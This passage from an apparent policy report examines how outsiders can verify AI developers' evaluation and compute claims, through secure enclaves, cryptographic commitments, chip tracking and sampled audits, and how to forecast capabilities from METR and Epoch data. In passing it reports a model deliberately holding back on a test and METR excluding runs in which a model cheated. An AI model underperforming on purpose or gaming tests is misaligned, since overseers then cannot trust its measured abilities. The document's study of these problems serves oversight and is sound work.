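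Pooled funding would not stop a developer from ending the arrangement. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess. An evaluator that publishes something damaging may not be invited back, so it may soften its language. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before findings are published. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would distort the public record. If four of ten reviews went badly and the developers withdrew from all four, the public would see only six favourable reports. A better contract would let the developer end future access but not suppress existing findings, and would let the evaluator announce the withdrawal. A legal duty to have an audit, like the one Illinois will impose from 2028, goes further,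 because a company that drops one auditor must find another.

In every arrangement so far, the developer decides first what to keep secret, but the evaluator's right to object varies. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose that OpenAI had removed anything, so a reader of the summary could not tell whether it was complete. At Anthropic, METR can say publicly that a redaction goes too far. A third party could settle such disputes by reading the full and redacted versions under a confidentiality agreement and reporting only whether the missing material changes the conclusion. For a few narrow facts, such as which model ran on a particular machine, a technical proof might remove the need to show anyone the secret.

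## Verifying with hardware and cryptography

Technical proof matters most when neither side will give way. An evaluator, a rival company or a foreign government may have no reason to believe a developer, and the developer may refuse to hand over the model that would settle the question. Suppose a developer reports that its new model broke into the simulated hospital network in 20% of attempts. Anyone who relies on that figure needs to verify four claims:

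- The score came from this model and not from a weaker one.
- This model is the one that customers and staff use.
- Training used as much computing as the developer reported.
- The developer did not hide another large training run, which could have produced a stronger model.

Cryptography and secure chips help establish which model someone tested or used. Verifying claims about computing depends more on counting chips and checking records of what they did.

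### Publishing a fingerprint of the model

A developer can publish a cryptographic commitment that identifies a model without revealing it. In the simplest version, the developer runs the file of weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single weight changes the whole string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the weights from the string or to build a second file that produces it. If the developer publishes the string on 1 March, anyone who later has access to the weights can hash them again to check that they are the ones that existed on that date.

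Hashing a model's weights takes little computation, and the technique is ready to use. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A computer that hashes one gigabyte a second would finish in about 33 minutes.

On its own, though, the fingerprint doesn't show what the model can do, and a developer with two models could publish the fingerprint of the weaker one. It is mainly useful when the developer publishes it before the evaluator chooses the questions, because the developer then can't train the model on those questions or substitute another model.

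### Testing inside a secure enclave

To link a score to a fingerprint, somebody has to run the test in a way that both sides trust. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, one side previously always had to take a risk. Either the developer sent out its model or the evaluator showed the developer its questions. OpenMined is a nonprofit that builds software to avoid this choice by using secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how a test in an enclave works:

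1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. The cloud company that owns the machine can't read it.
3. The enclave hashes each layer of its software as it loads, and signs the hashes with the chip's key. This signed report is the attestation.
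4. The developer and the evaluator each check the signature and compare the hashes with those of software they trust. Each also supplies a random number that the report must include, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.
5. The developer then uploads the weights and the evaluator uploads the questions. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

If the enclave also hashes the weights, the result includes the model's fingerprint. Both sides still have to trust the manufacturer to protect its keys and not to collude with the cloud company. They also have to trust the software, because a program that nobody has inspected could copy the questions out of the enclave.

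OpenMined first tried this with Anthropic and the British institute in 2024, using an old public model, GPT-2, and five rows of test data. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the process took 28 minutes. Moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the code.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a proprietary Google model. The evaluators were the Singapore AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a research institute that works on auditing AI. AVERI used questions that no model had ever processed, on subjects including cyberattacks and biological weapons. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and the design kept Google from seeing the questions.

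The pilot gave a weaker guarantee than the full design would. Google could not easily rebuild the model's software from open components, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get identical hashes, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. Because Google also owned the model and ran the cloud, an evaluator who distrusted Google would have had good reason to hesitate to rely on the guarantee. Trask and colleagues disclose these gaps and intend to work on them.

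Trask and colleagues cite a computing overhead of less than 5%, which is not a serious obstacle. Scaling up is harder, because the pilot ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and a trillion-parameter model would need at least 25 such chips just to hold its weights. The chips would have to exchange data over encrypted links, and the timing of their messages could leak information about the model.

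In March 2026, CAISI agreed to research evaluation methods with OpenMined for cases in which the model, data or benchmark must stay confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). Such methods would suit the classified cyber benchmark, because officials could test a developer's model without showing the developer the tasks. But the agreement covers only research, and NIST's examples concern AI's effects on work and productivity.

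### Checking which model is in use

A verified score is of little use to the public if customers get a different model. The machines that serve customers can also produce attestations, and anyone can compare their fingerprints with those of the tested model. This technology is already on sale. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model in an enclave and publishes the approved versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions. The software must be included because the same weights can score very differently with a different scaffold.

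Any update changes the fingerprint completely, whether it corrects a minor fault or doubles the model's ability. The monitor learns that the model has changed but has to retest it to find out how much its abilities changed. Attestation also covers only the machines that provide it. If 900 of a developer's 1,000 servers provide attestation, the other 100 could be running a stronger model for staff.

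*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a spot check for servers without enclaves. The provider commits to all the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. The customer picks one number in the output, asks for the numbers that produced it, and checks the calculation against the committed weights. The customer then picks one of those numbers and repeats the check, layer by layer, back to the question. A provider that used a very different model would have to fake numbers that fit the promised model's weights along a path it couldn't predict.

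Preparing this evidence takes milliseconds, but it reveals some of the model's internal numbers. The guarantee also covers only models that behave substantially differently, so a provider might be able to use a lightly modified one without being caught.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip manufacturer. It convinces a verifier that a model the developer has committed to produced a stated result, without revealing anything else about the weights. The developer rewrites the model's calculation as equations between polynomials, which are expressions such as 3x² + 2x + 1. Two different polynomials of degree 10 can agree at no more than 10 points. If the verifier tests one point chosen at random from a trillion, a false equation has at most a one in 100 billion chance of passing. A few random checks can therefore verify an enormous calculation, and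 further cryptography hides the numbers in it.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to trained language models. The auditor chooses a scoring rule, the developer commits to the weights, and the auditor sends the test text only after that. The developer then runs the model and proves that the committed weights produced the score. Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof for a 512-token text would take 41–59 seconds to produce for models of 1.1–1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. The auditor can check the proof in under half a second. They timed the main operations separately on artificial inputs and added the times, so a complete proof could take longer.

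*Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports proving times of 104 seconds for the small version of GPT-2 and 526 seconds for the large one, on only 16 tokens and without specialised AI chips. Frontier models are far larger than GPT-2, and tests of agents involve far more text. Anchuri and colleagues say a full proof usually costs at least 1,000 times as much as the original calculation. At 1,000 times, the $17,000 run in which GPT-6 Astra scored 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3 would cost about $17 million to prove.

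Liang and colleagues' scheme has other drawbacks for an auditor. The auditor has to know the model's architecture, which Anthropic withholds even from METR's embedded team. The developer sees the test text, so the auditor can't reuse it as a secret test. The proof covers a copy of the model with its weights rounded to whole numbers, which might behave slightly differently from the original. Enclaves are much more promising for long, secret tests of large models.

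| Tool | What it can show | What must still be trusted | Cost at a trillion parameters | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The model has not changed since a given date | The hash function, and whoever compares the weights | About half an hour for a simple hash | Ready |
| Attestation | The stated software and model ran on a genuine chip | The manufacturer, the software and often the cloud company | Under 5% extra on one chip, unproven across many | Pilots with small models; commercial services for identifying a model in use |
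| Zero-knowledge proof | A committed model produced a stated result | The mathematics and the proof software | At least 1,000 times the original calculation | Research prototypes |

None of these tools shows that the model performed as well as it could. An attestation can correctly link a score of 20% to a model that was holding back and could have scored 45%.

### Counting chips

To check how much computing a developer did, a monitor can start with the chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, note that data and algorithms are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced chips. An official registry could track each AI chip from the factory to a data centre and through every later sale.

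Much of this information already exists. Koopmanschap and Barten report in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could identify many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Even 100,000 chips working together could reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in 33 days, at the speed and utilisation assumed earlier for a training run.

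A registry shows who bought a chip, but the chip may have moved since. A chip could prove its approximate location by sending signed replies to servers in known places. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slow connection can make it look further away but never closer. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracts the chip's private key could fake its location by having another machine answer in its place.

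*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gave location checks built into chips its lowest grade for readiness, which means the technology lacked even working prototypes. It gave its highest grade to tracking shipments through manufacturers and to inspecting data centres, where people can count the chips.

Cloud providers can supply another record, showing how many chips a customer rented and for how long. Sastry and colleagues discuss requiring providers to report large training runs. If a developer splits its work among three providers, each may see only a third of it, so the monitor has to combine their reports. A developer that owns its data centres would be reporting on itself, so its report would add no independent evidence.

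### Checking what the chips did

Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre records all its jobs and inspectors verify the records. The operator then shows that too little chip time is left for an undeclared training run. For example, 10,000 chips running for 90 days provide 21.6 million chip-hours. If inspectors can account for 20.5 million, the remaining 1.1 million could supply about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the European threshold of 10²⁵.

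Inspectors can verify a training job by re-running part of it. They start from a saved checkpoint, repeat a short stretch of training with the declared code and data, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. Repeating 1% of a job takes about 1% of its computing. But the same calculation can come out slightly differently on different chips, which gives a dishonest developer some room to hide changes. Inspectors also need a data centre that both sides trust to protect the code and data, a requirement Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

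A developer could also falsify the records. To make this harder, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that hashes all the data passing through the cables between a data centre and the outside world. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the developer keeps the data. Later, the inspector can pick any hash and require the developer to send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it against the declared jobs. Passive splitters in the optical cables let the developer see exactly what the inspector receives, so the two sides don't need a processor that both trust.

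The device is still a design, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. It would make it hard to send out the results of a hidden job unnoticed, but it would not stop the job from running. Guards would still have to watch the doors, because two terabytes of weights fit on a portable drive.

### What a random sample can find

Inspectors don't need to check every job. If a developer misreports 1% of its jobs, the probability that 300 random checks find at least one of them is:

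1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

This figure hardly depends on the total number of jobs, so 300 checks work about as well for a million jobs as for 10,000. Detecting rarer violations takes more checks. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would detect a misreporting rate of 0.1% with 96% probability.

The chance of finding a hidden training run also depends on whether inspectors sample jobs or chip-hours. If they checked 300 of 100,000 jobs at random, they would have only a 0.3% chance of finding a single hidden run. If that run used 20% of the chip-hours, checking 14 randomly chosen chip-hours would give them a 96% chance.

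Sampling can't detect jobs that are missing from the records. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 jobs and wants to conceal 100 of them. If it gives false descriptions of 40 and leaves the other 60 out of the records, 300 random checks have about a 70% chance of finding a false description. If it leaves out all 100, or runs them in an undeclared data centre, inspectors would find no false descriptions even if they checked all 9,900 recorded jobs.

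### Looking for undeclared data centres

A monitor needs outside evidence, such as satellite images and electricity use, to find work that is missing from the records. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how this evidence weakens as a data centre gets smaller. The last column of the table shows how long each data centre would take to reach 10²⁵ FLOP at 35% utilisation.

| Size in H100 chips | Power | What an observer sees | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP |
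|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on an unusually small building | 33 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 11 months |
| 100 | 100 kW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | 9 years |

They cite a program for classifying satellite images that found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed every one below. This is a single public analysis, and it assumes that nobody is trying to hide the facility. Intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think monitors could completely rule out even a concealed site with 100,000 chips.

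A site with 1,000 chips is hard to spot but would need most of a year to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Better training methods will let it reach the same capability sooner. If they halve the compute needed every eight months, then 16 months from now the site could match today's 10²⁵-FLOP model in under three months. Several small sites could also share one training run. Partly for these reasons, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret buildings.

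Verifiers can also get information from people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, would have verifiers interview AI researchers, hardware vendors and air-conditioning technicians, and track chips on the black market.

### Verification between rival states

A government can spend far more on cheating than a company can. According to the proposed treaty, the security of current AI chips would probably not withstand attacks by states. Governments may also distrust the manufacturers. The enclaves in the two pilots relied on chips from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which are all American companies, so the Chinese government might not trust an attestation that the US government accepts.

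Rival states would therefore do better to combine several methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out a framework with checks that run on the chip, outside it and through people. Scher and Thiergart expect most of the methods they survey to need years of research, but argue that physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras now if both governments let them in.

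### Tools that only monitor

Many of these tools come from proposals to limit or halt AI development, but some are useful even when development is not limited. Sastry and colleagues separate "visibility", the ability to track AI development, from allocating computing power and enforcing rules. Their visibility measures are estimates from public information, cloud reporting, a chip registry, and privacy-preserving monitoring of workloads. Attested tests, partial re-runs and records of network traffic also provide information without stopping anyone from training a model.

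Other proposals are means of control, which monitoring does not require. They include kill switches, caps on chip speed, and chips that stop working unless an authority renews their licence. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between groups of chips, so that the groups could still run models for customers but could not train a large model together.

Some technologies can restrict AI development as well as monitor it. A secure chip might only sign a record of what it ran, or it might also require permission to run. Whoever controls the permissions could then stop a lawful project. A monitoring agreement should therefore specify chips that can report work but can't block it. To protect privacy, it should also exempt small amounts of computing, as Sastry and colleagues recommend.

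### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have something more direct to measure. They can weigh a country's plutonium and enriched uranium, compare the totals with its records, and seal the stores. A bomb requires kilograms of this material, so a missing quantity is itself a warning.

Inspectors can count chips too, but they learn much less from the count about what the owner has done. The owner can use the same 10,000 chips to serve customers in March and train a new model in April, and training doesn't use them up. The number of chips needed for a given capability also falls as methods improve. Unlike plutonium, a trained model's weights can be copied at almost no cost.

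Even with perfect verification, the monitor would have to infer what a model can do. Suppose it knows that a developer used 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model with a particular fingerprint, gave customers that same model and ran no other large job. It still doesn't know whether the model can attack a hospital, because the amount of computing is only a rough guide to capability. The monitor would have to test the model and judge whether the test had brought out the model's full ability.

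## Forecasting capabilities from the record

A test measures what a model can do when it is tested, but a hospital that needs six months to repair its network has to know what models will be able to do six months from now. A monitor can estimate this by extrapolating from its past results, provided the results are comparable and the forecast accounts for errors in them.

### The steps of a forecast

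1. Define a target that people will later be able to recognise. "AI can replace a programmer" is too vague, whereas "a model reaches a 50% time horizon of 167 hours" names a measure and a level.
2. Collect a series of results from the same measure, and record which version of the test and which tools each model had.
3. Fit a trend to the series and extend it to the target.
4. Give a range that covers both the scatter around the trend and possible changes in the measure.
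5. Publish the forecast with its date, and later compare it with what happened.

### From 12 hours to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in METR's measurements. To get from one to the other, the horizon has to double 3.8 times:

log₂(167 / 12) = 3.8

In January 2026 METR gave three doubling times, which depend on how far back the record goes. The table counts from 1 February 2026.

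| Start of the record | Doubling time | Time to 167 hours at 50% success | Date at 50% | Date at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 747 days | February 2028 | December 2029 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 497 days | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 337 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |

The dates in the last column are later because a model's 80% horizon is much shorter than its 50% horizon. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was 10.7 times its 80% horizon. If Opus 4.6 had the same ratio, its 80% horizon was about 67 minutes, and reaching 167 hours takes 7.2 doublings. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found a typical ratio of about five, which would make the middle date almost five months earlier. It also found that the 80% horizon grows at a similar rate to the 50% horizon, so the same doubling times can apply to both.

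A trend that starts in 2019 covers the longest period, but its earliest models could complete only tasks that take people seconds, and METR never tested them on its current tasks. A trend that starts in 2024 reflects current training methods but includes few models, so one unusual result can change its slope.

### When the measure changes

METR's doubling times also depend on its choice of tasks. In January it enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, removing 15 faulty or unsuitable ones and revising 53. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because two versions of GPT-4 now scored lower and GPT-5 scored higher. With the old doubling time, models would be forecast to reach tasks that take a working month after 628 days instead of 497, although none of the models had changed.

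METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the 131-day estimate, which implies that models will reach a working-month horizon between March and October 2027. The interval accounts for variation from the choice of tasks and runs, but not for mistakes in the method. METR (2026) corrected one such mistake soon afterwards, in March 2026. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less.

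The 12-hour starting point includes this correction, but all three doubling times predate it. The correction lowers the recent end of the trend line and makes it less steep, so the corrected doubling times should be somewhat longer. A 20% cut removes about a third of a doubling. The series since 2024 contains roughly six doublings, so this would lengthen the doubling time from 89 days to about 94 and delay the forecast date for reaching a working month by less than three weeks.

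Errors in the starting point can matter more. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was six hours, the forecast needs one more doubling, which adds 131 days at the middle rate. The treatment of cheating can matter even more. A forecaster who started from METR's 71-hour figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, which excludes runs with cheating, would expect any later milestone almost a year sooner than one who started from METR's usual figure of 11.3 hours.

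In a note for METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors warns that many people overstate the precision of these measurements. A reasonable forecast for when AI will complete tasks that take a person a working month, at 50% success, would range at least from the start of 2027 to early 2028. Giving only a date in June 2027 would hide how much the forecast depends on the choice of starting year.

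The long-run trend was much too slow for 2025. METR's first paper found a doubling time of seven months, which implies 2.4-fold growth in nine months, but the same note reports that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper.

The record for 2026 is less clear. The three doubling times predict horizons of about 25, 37 and 64 hours for a model released in early September, when GPT-6 Astra came out. Recent models including Astra reportedly reached about 40 hours on METR's new suite in November. The middle rate fits best, but part of the apparent growth could be due to Kinniment and colleagues changing the test.

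### What Costa found in the public record

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as an attempt to forecast when AI would reach certain milestones. Costa concluded that the public data could not support such forecasts without strong extra assumptions, so the paper audits the data instead. The audit covers 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026, of which 27 are closed and 35 have downloadable weights.

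Many forecasts predict capability from training compute, and fitting that relationship requires models with known values for both. Costa found compute estimates for 43 of the 62 systems and METR horizons for 26, but both for only seven. All the open models had a compute estimate, but none had a horizon. Nineteen closed models had no compute estimate, including every closed model released in 2026.

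A forecast of horizons from compute therefore rests on seven older models. It must also assume the same relationship holds for the newest closed models, which officials most need to know about. With only seven points, forecasters can't separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods, because compute grew and methods improved over the same years. The gaps in the data also aren't random, because developers decide whether to disclose their compute.

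Costa also found that 52 of 71 quantitative results (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. Costa measured this concentration by adding up the squares of the sources' shares, which gives 0.542. The inverse, 1.85, is the number of equally large sources that would produce the same concentration.

Results from one programme can share an error that averaging does not remove. If 52 independent measurements were each off by about 40% in random directions, most of the errors would cancel, and the average would be off by only about 6%. But if all 52 used the same tasks, and those tasks made every model look 40% better, the average would still be 40% too high. A narrow range around a trend drawn from one programme can therefore give false confidence.

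The third finding is that revising a test can change the measured growth rate. Costa used a logarithmic scale to compare the old and new horizons of the seven models that METR had measured on both its old and new suites. A slope of 1 would mean that the new suite raised or lowered every horizon by the same percentage, leaving the growth rate unchanged. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390, so the new suite widened the gaps between models.

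In METR's table, for example, between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon rose from 8.5 to 289 minutes on the old suite, or 5.1 doublings. On the new suite, it rose from 3.6 to 320 minutes, or 6.5 doublings. A forecaster who combined old-suite results for early models with new-suite results for later ones would mistake some of the difference between the suites for progress.

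Seven common models are too few to measure the stretching well. Costa estimates that seven are enough to reliably detect a slope that differs from 1 by about 25%, but that detecting a 10% difference would take about 31. The measured slope can also depend on the choice of scale. For six models tested on both MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, the slope was 0.98 with one standard transformation of the scores and 1.98 with another.

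The paper is a single-author preprint with an incomplete sample. Costa chose systems partly because they had the data needed for the planned forecast, and lists four that are missing. Because the sample was chosen to study METR's horizons, it naturally contains many METR results, so the 73% can't be read as METR's share of all AI measurement. Developers may also have much denser private records. The findings about the seven models depend less on the sample, because anyone can check them against the published figures.

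Costa proposes that forecasters publish their measurement choices along with the forecast. They would state the test version and how it connects to earlier ones, the tools and computing budget, which models support the trend, and how independent the sources are. They would also decide in advance how to score the forecast.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Combining many tests is one way to rely less on any single one. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks using the curve from Ho and colleagues, which relates a model's score to the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, both measured on the same scale.

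Two models with no benchmark in common can be compared through a third model that shares a benchmark with each. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark and model B scores 73%. If the benchmark's curve has a slope of one, B is one unit more capable than A. On a harder benchmark with the same slope, B scores 27% and model C scores 50%, so C is one unit above B and two units above A.

The calculation finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, excluding models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty would not change the fit, so they set the zero point at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older reasoning test. The public index uses the same method with different units.

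The method assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves interpreting images, while some Gemini models showed the reverse. The newest benchmarks also look harder than they are, because too few models have scored well on them to fit the curve accurately.

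These differences persist among the latest models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Astra scores 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. An official worried about cyberattacks could learn more from the software engineering scores than from the overall ranking.

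The index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 166 for Astra in September 2026, or about 15 points a year. Epoch AI's September analysis puts growth at 14 points a year since September 2024, so the past year looks like a continuation of the trend. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

A steady trend among released models doesn't rule out faster progress inside a company, as METR's 1.9-fold estimate for Anthropic suggests. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

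At 14 points a year, the index would reach about 180 in September 2027, but this forecast is hard to act on because a score of 180 does not correspond to any particular task. Ho and colleagues tried to solve this problem by relating capability to time horizon. On their original scale, the best models gained 0.55 units a year. The time horizon doubles with each gain of about 0.19 units, so a small error in estimated capability produces a large error in hours. Ho and colleagues forecast a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

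### Whether the growth is exponential

A constant doubling time means exponential growth, which cannot continue forever. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that this growth may already have been ending in 2025. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025. Such a curve grows almost exponentially at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. The fitted curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, halfway to its ceiling.

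The S-curve fitted the horizons much better than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 against 340. But Ge and colleagues measured error in minutes, which gives the longest horizons the most weight, whereas METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons, which gives every doubling equal weight. The S-curve also has an extra parameter to adjust. Ge and colleagues accept that this makes the comparison unfair, and that they had no later data on which to test either curve.

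That data now exists. METR measured horizons of 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. If the curve had reached half its ceiling between those dates, the ceiling was roughly 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 exceeded that by the end of 2025, with 289 minutes on the same tasks, though its interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours, which left little doubt that the ceiling was wrong.

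Ge and colleagues also offered a more elaborate model, in which a horizon is the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for its training in step-by-step reasoning. They estimated that the first curve was steepest in November 2024 and that the second would be steepest in June 2026. The product of several S-curves that start at different times can look exponential until the last one flattens. Fast growth would then continue only if developers kept finding new techniques as productive as reasoning.

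Their projection stayed close to METR's until about July 2026 and then levelled off. Extending METR's seven-month trend from the newest model in their data gives a horizon of about six hours by that July, but Opus 4.6 already had twice that in February, so both projections were too low. The 40 hours reported in November suggest that no plateau had begun, but the test had changed, so this is weaker evidence than another result on the old tasks would have been.

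These data don't rule out a ceiling on growth. METR explains that the left side of an S-curve looks exponential, so small differences in early data can produce wildly different ceilings. That is a good reason not to trust a fitted ceiling. METR also looked directly for obstacles to growth in its review of Anthropic. According to Infobae, it saw no evidence of major limits in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. METR had changed its mind several times during the review and said it was not confident in that conclusion.

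Progress on tests could also outpace progress on real work. Naam reports that the 80% horizon of OpenAI's agents on real research tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The record covers only four months at one company, and a change in the tasks staff delegated could have affected the result. Still, forecasts of how much research AI will do should start from records of that work where they exist.

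### Predicting loss before training

Developers can forecast one property of a model before they train it. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, averaged over a large sample. It falls in a regular way as developers use larger models and more data. A common formula for this, known as a scaling law, is:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. E is the loss that remains at any scale, because text is never completely predictable. The developer estimates the other constants from small models and then uses them to calculate the loss of a large one.

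In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained about 1,000 models to improve this formula. Their version lets the benefit of extra data depend on model size. They used results from smaller models to predict the loss of a 25.1-billion-parameter model, with an error of 0.47%. The average error across all their test cases was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for the older formula.

These percentages are small, but so are the differences in loss between models. If ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 10%, a 0.5% error in the predicted loss is equivalent to misjudging the compute by about 12%, and a 2.68% error is equivalent to misjudging it by nearly 80%.

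Particular skills are much less predictable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed earlier studies and found that test scores closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) lists other irregular patterns, including scores that fall as models grow and scores that fall and then rise.

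Part of the reason is that loss averages a vast number of predictions, so even a slight improvement shows up. Tests of a skill usually count only complete successes. Suppose three models of increasing size succeed at a cyberattack in 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% of attempts. If each is tested 200 times, all three will probably score zero. The next two models in the series would succeed in 1% and 10% of attempts, and the ability would seem to have appeared suddenly. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also argues that sudden capabilities are hard to predict because smaller models all appear to perform alike.

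Forecasters can try to get an earlier signal by measuring how much probability a model assigns to the right answer, even when the model chooses a different one. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) finds that this is only of limited help, because that probability can also change abruptly and some tasks are far harder than others.

The relationship between loss and skill also changes with the training data. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, models with the same loss have the same capabilities as long as they were trained on the same data. A developer that adds a large collection of code to the training data could improve a model's programming much more than would be predicted from its overall loss.

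Training after the main run complicates the forecast further. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites research in which extra training on the kind of task being tested made scores look more predictable, but mixed up the effects of scale with those of time. A developer could therefore predict a planned model's loss for officials with some confidence, without knowing whether the model could take over a hospital's network. Testing checkpoints during training would reduce that uncertainty before the model is finished.

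### The record of experts and forecasting platforms

Some questions, such as when AI will be able to do almost every job, have no data series to extend, so forecasters rely on judgement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, reviews the main forecasting methods. Language models drafted most of the text, and researchers checked and revised it.

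Surveys of AI researchers have produced unstable answers. In 2022 the median respondent gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey the date was 2047. When the same survey asked about the full automation of labour, the median was 2116. The two questions differ somewhat, since automating work also requires companies to adopt the technology, but a gap of 69 years suggests that many answers depended on the wording.

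Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus collect predictions from many people and score them once the answer is known. Metaculus users' median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Platforms react faster than yearly surveys and have a good record on well-defined short-term questions. However, they need narrow criteria to settle a question, and these criteria may make AGI appear closer. Sarma and colleagues also caution that accuracy on short-term questions may not carry over to unprecedented events.

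Nobody can yet say whether 2033 or 2047 was the better answer, but some shorter-range forecasts can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a standing panel of AI experts, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) put the panel's median date for AGI at 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on earlier questions, gave 2047. Underestimating progress on benchmarks is a reason to give these dates less weight, but it doesn't prove they are too late, because the panel used a demanding definition of AGI.

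Specialists close to the data have made the same kind of mistake. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected AI to speed up research at Anthropic substantially, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's estimate of about 1.9 times is uncertain, but even the bottom of its interval, 1.5, is above Greenblatt's range.

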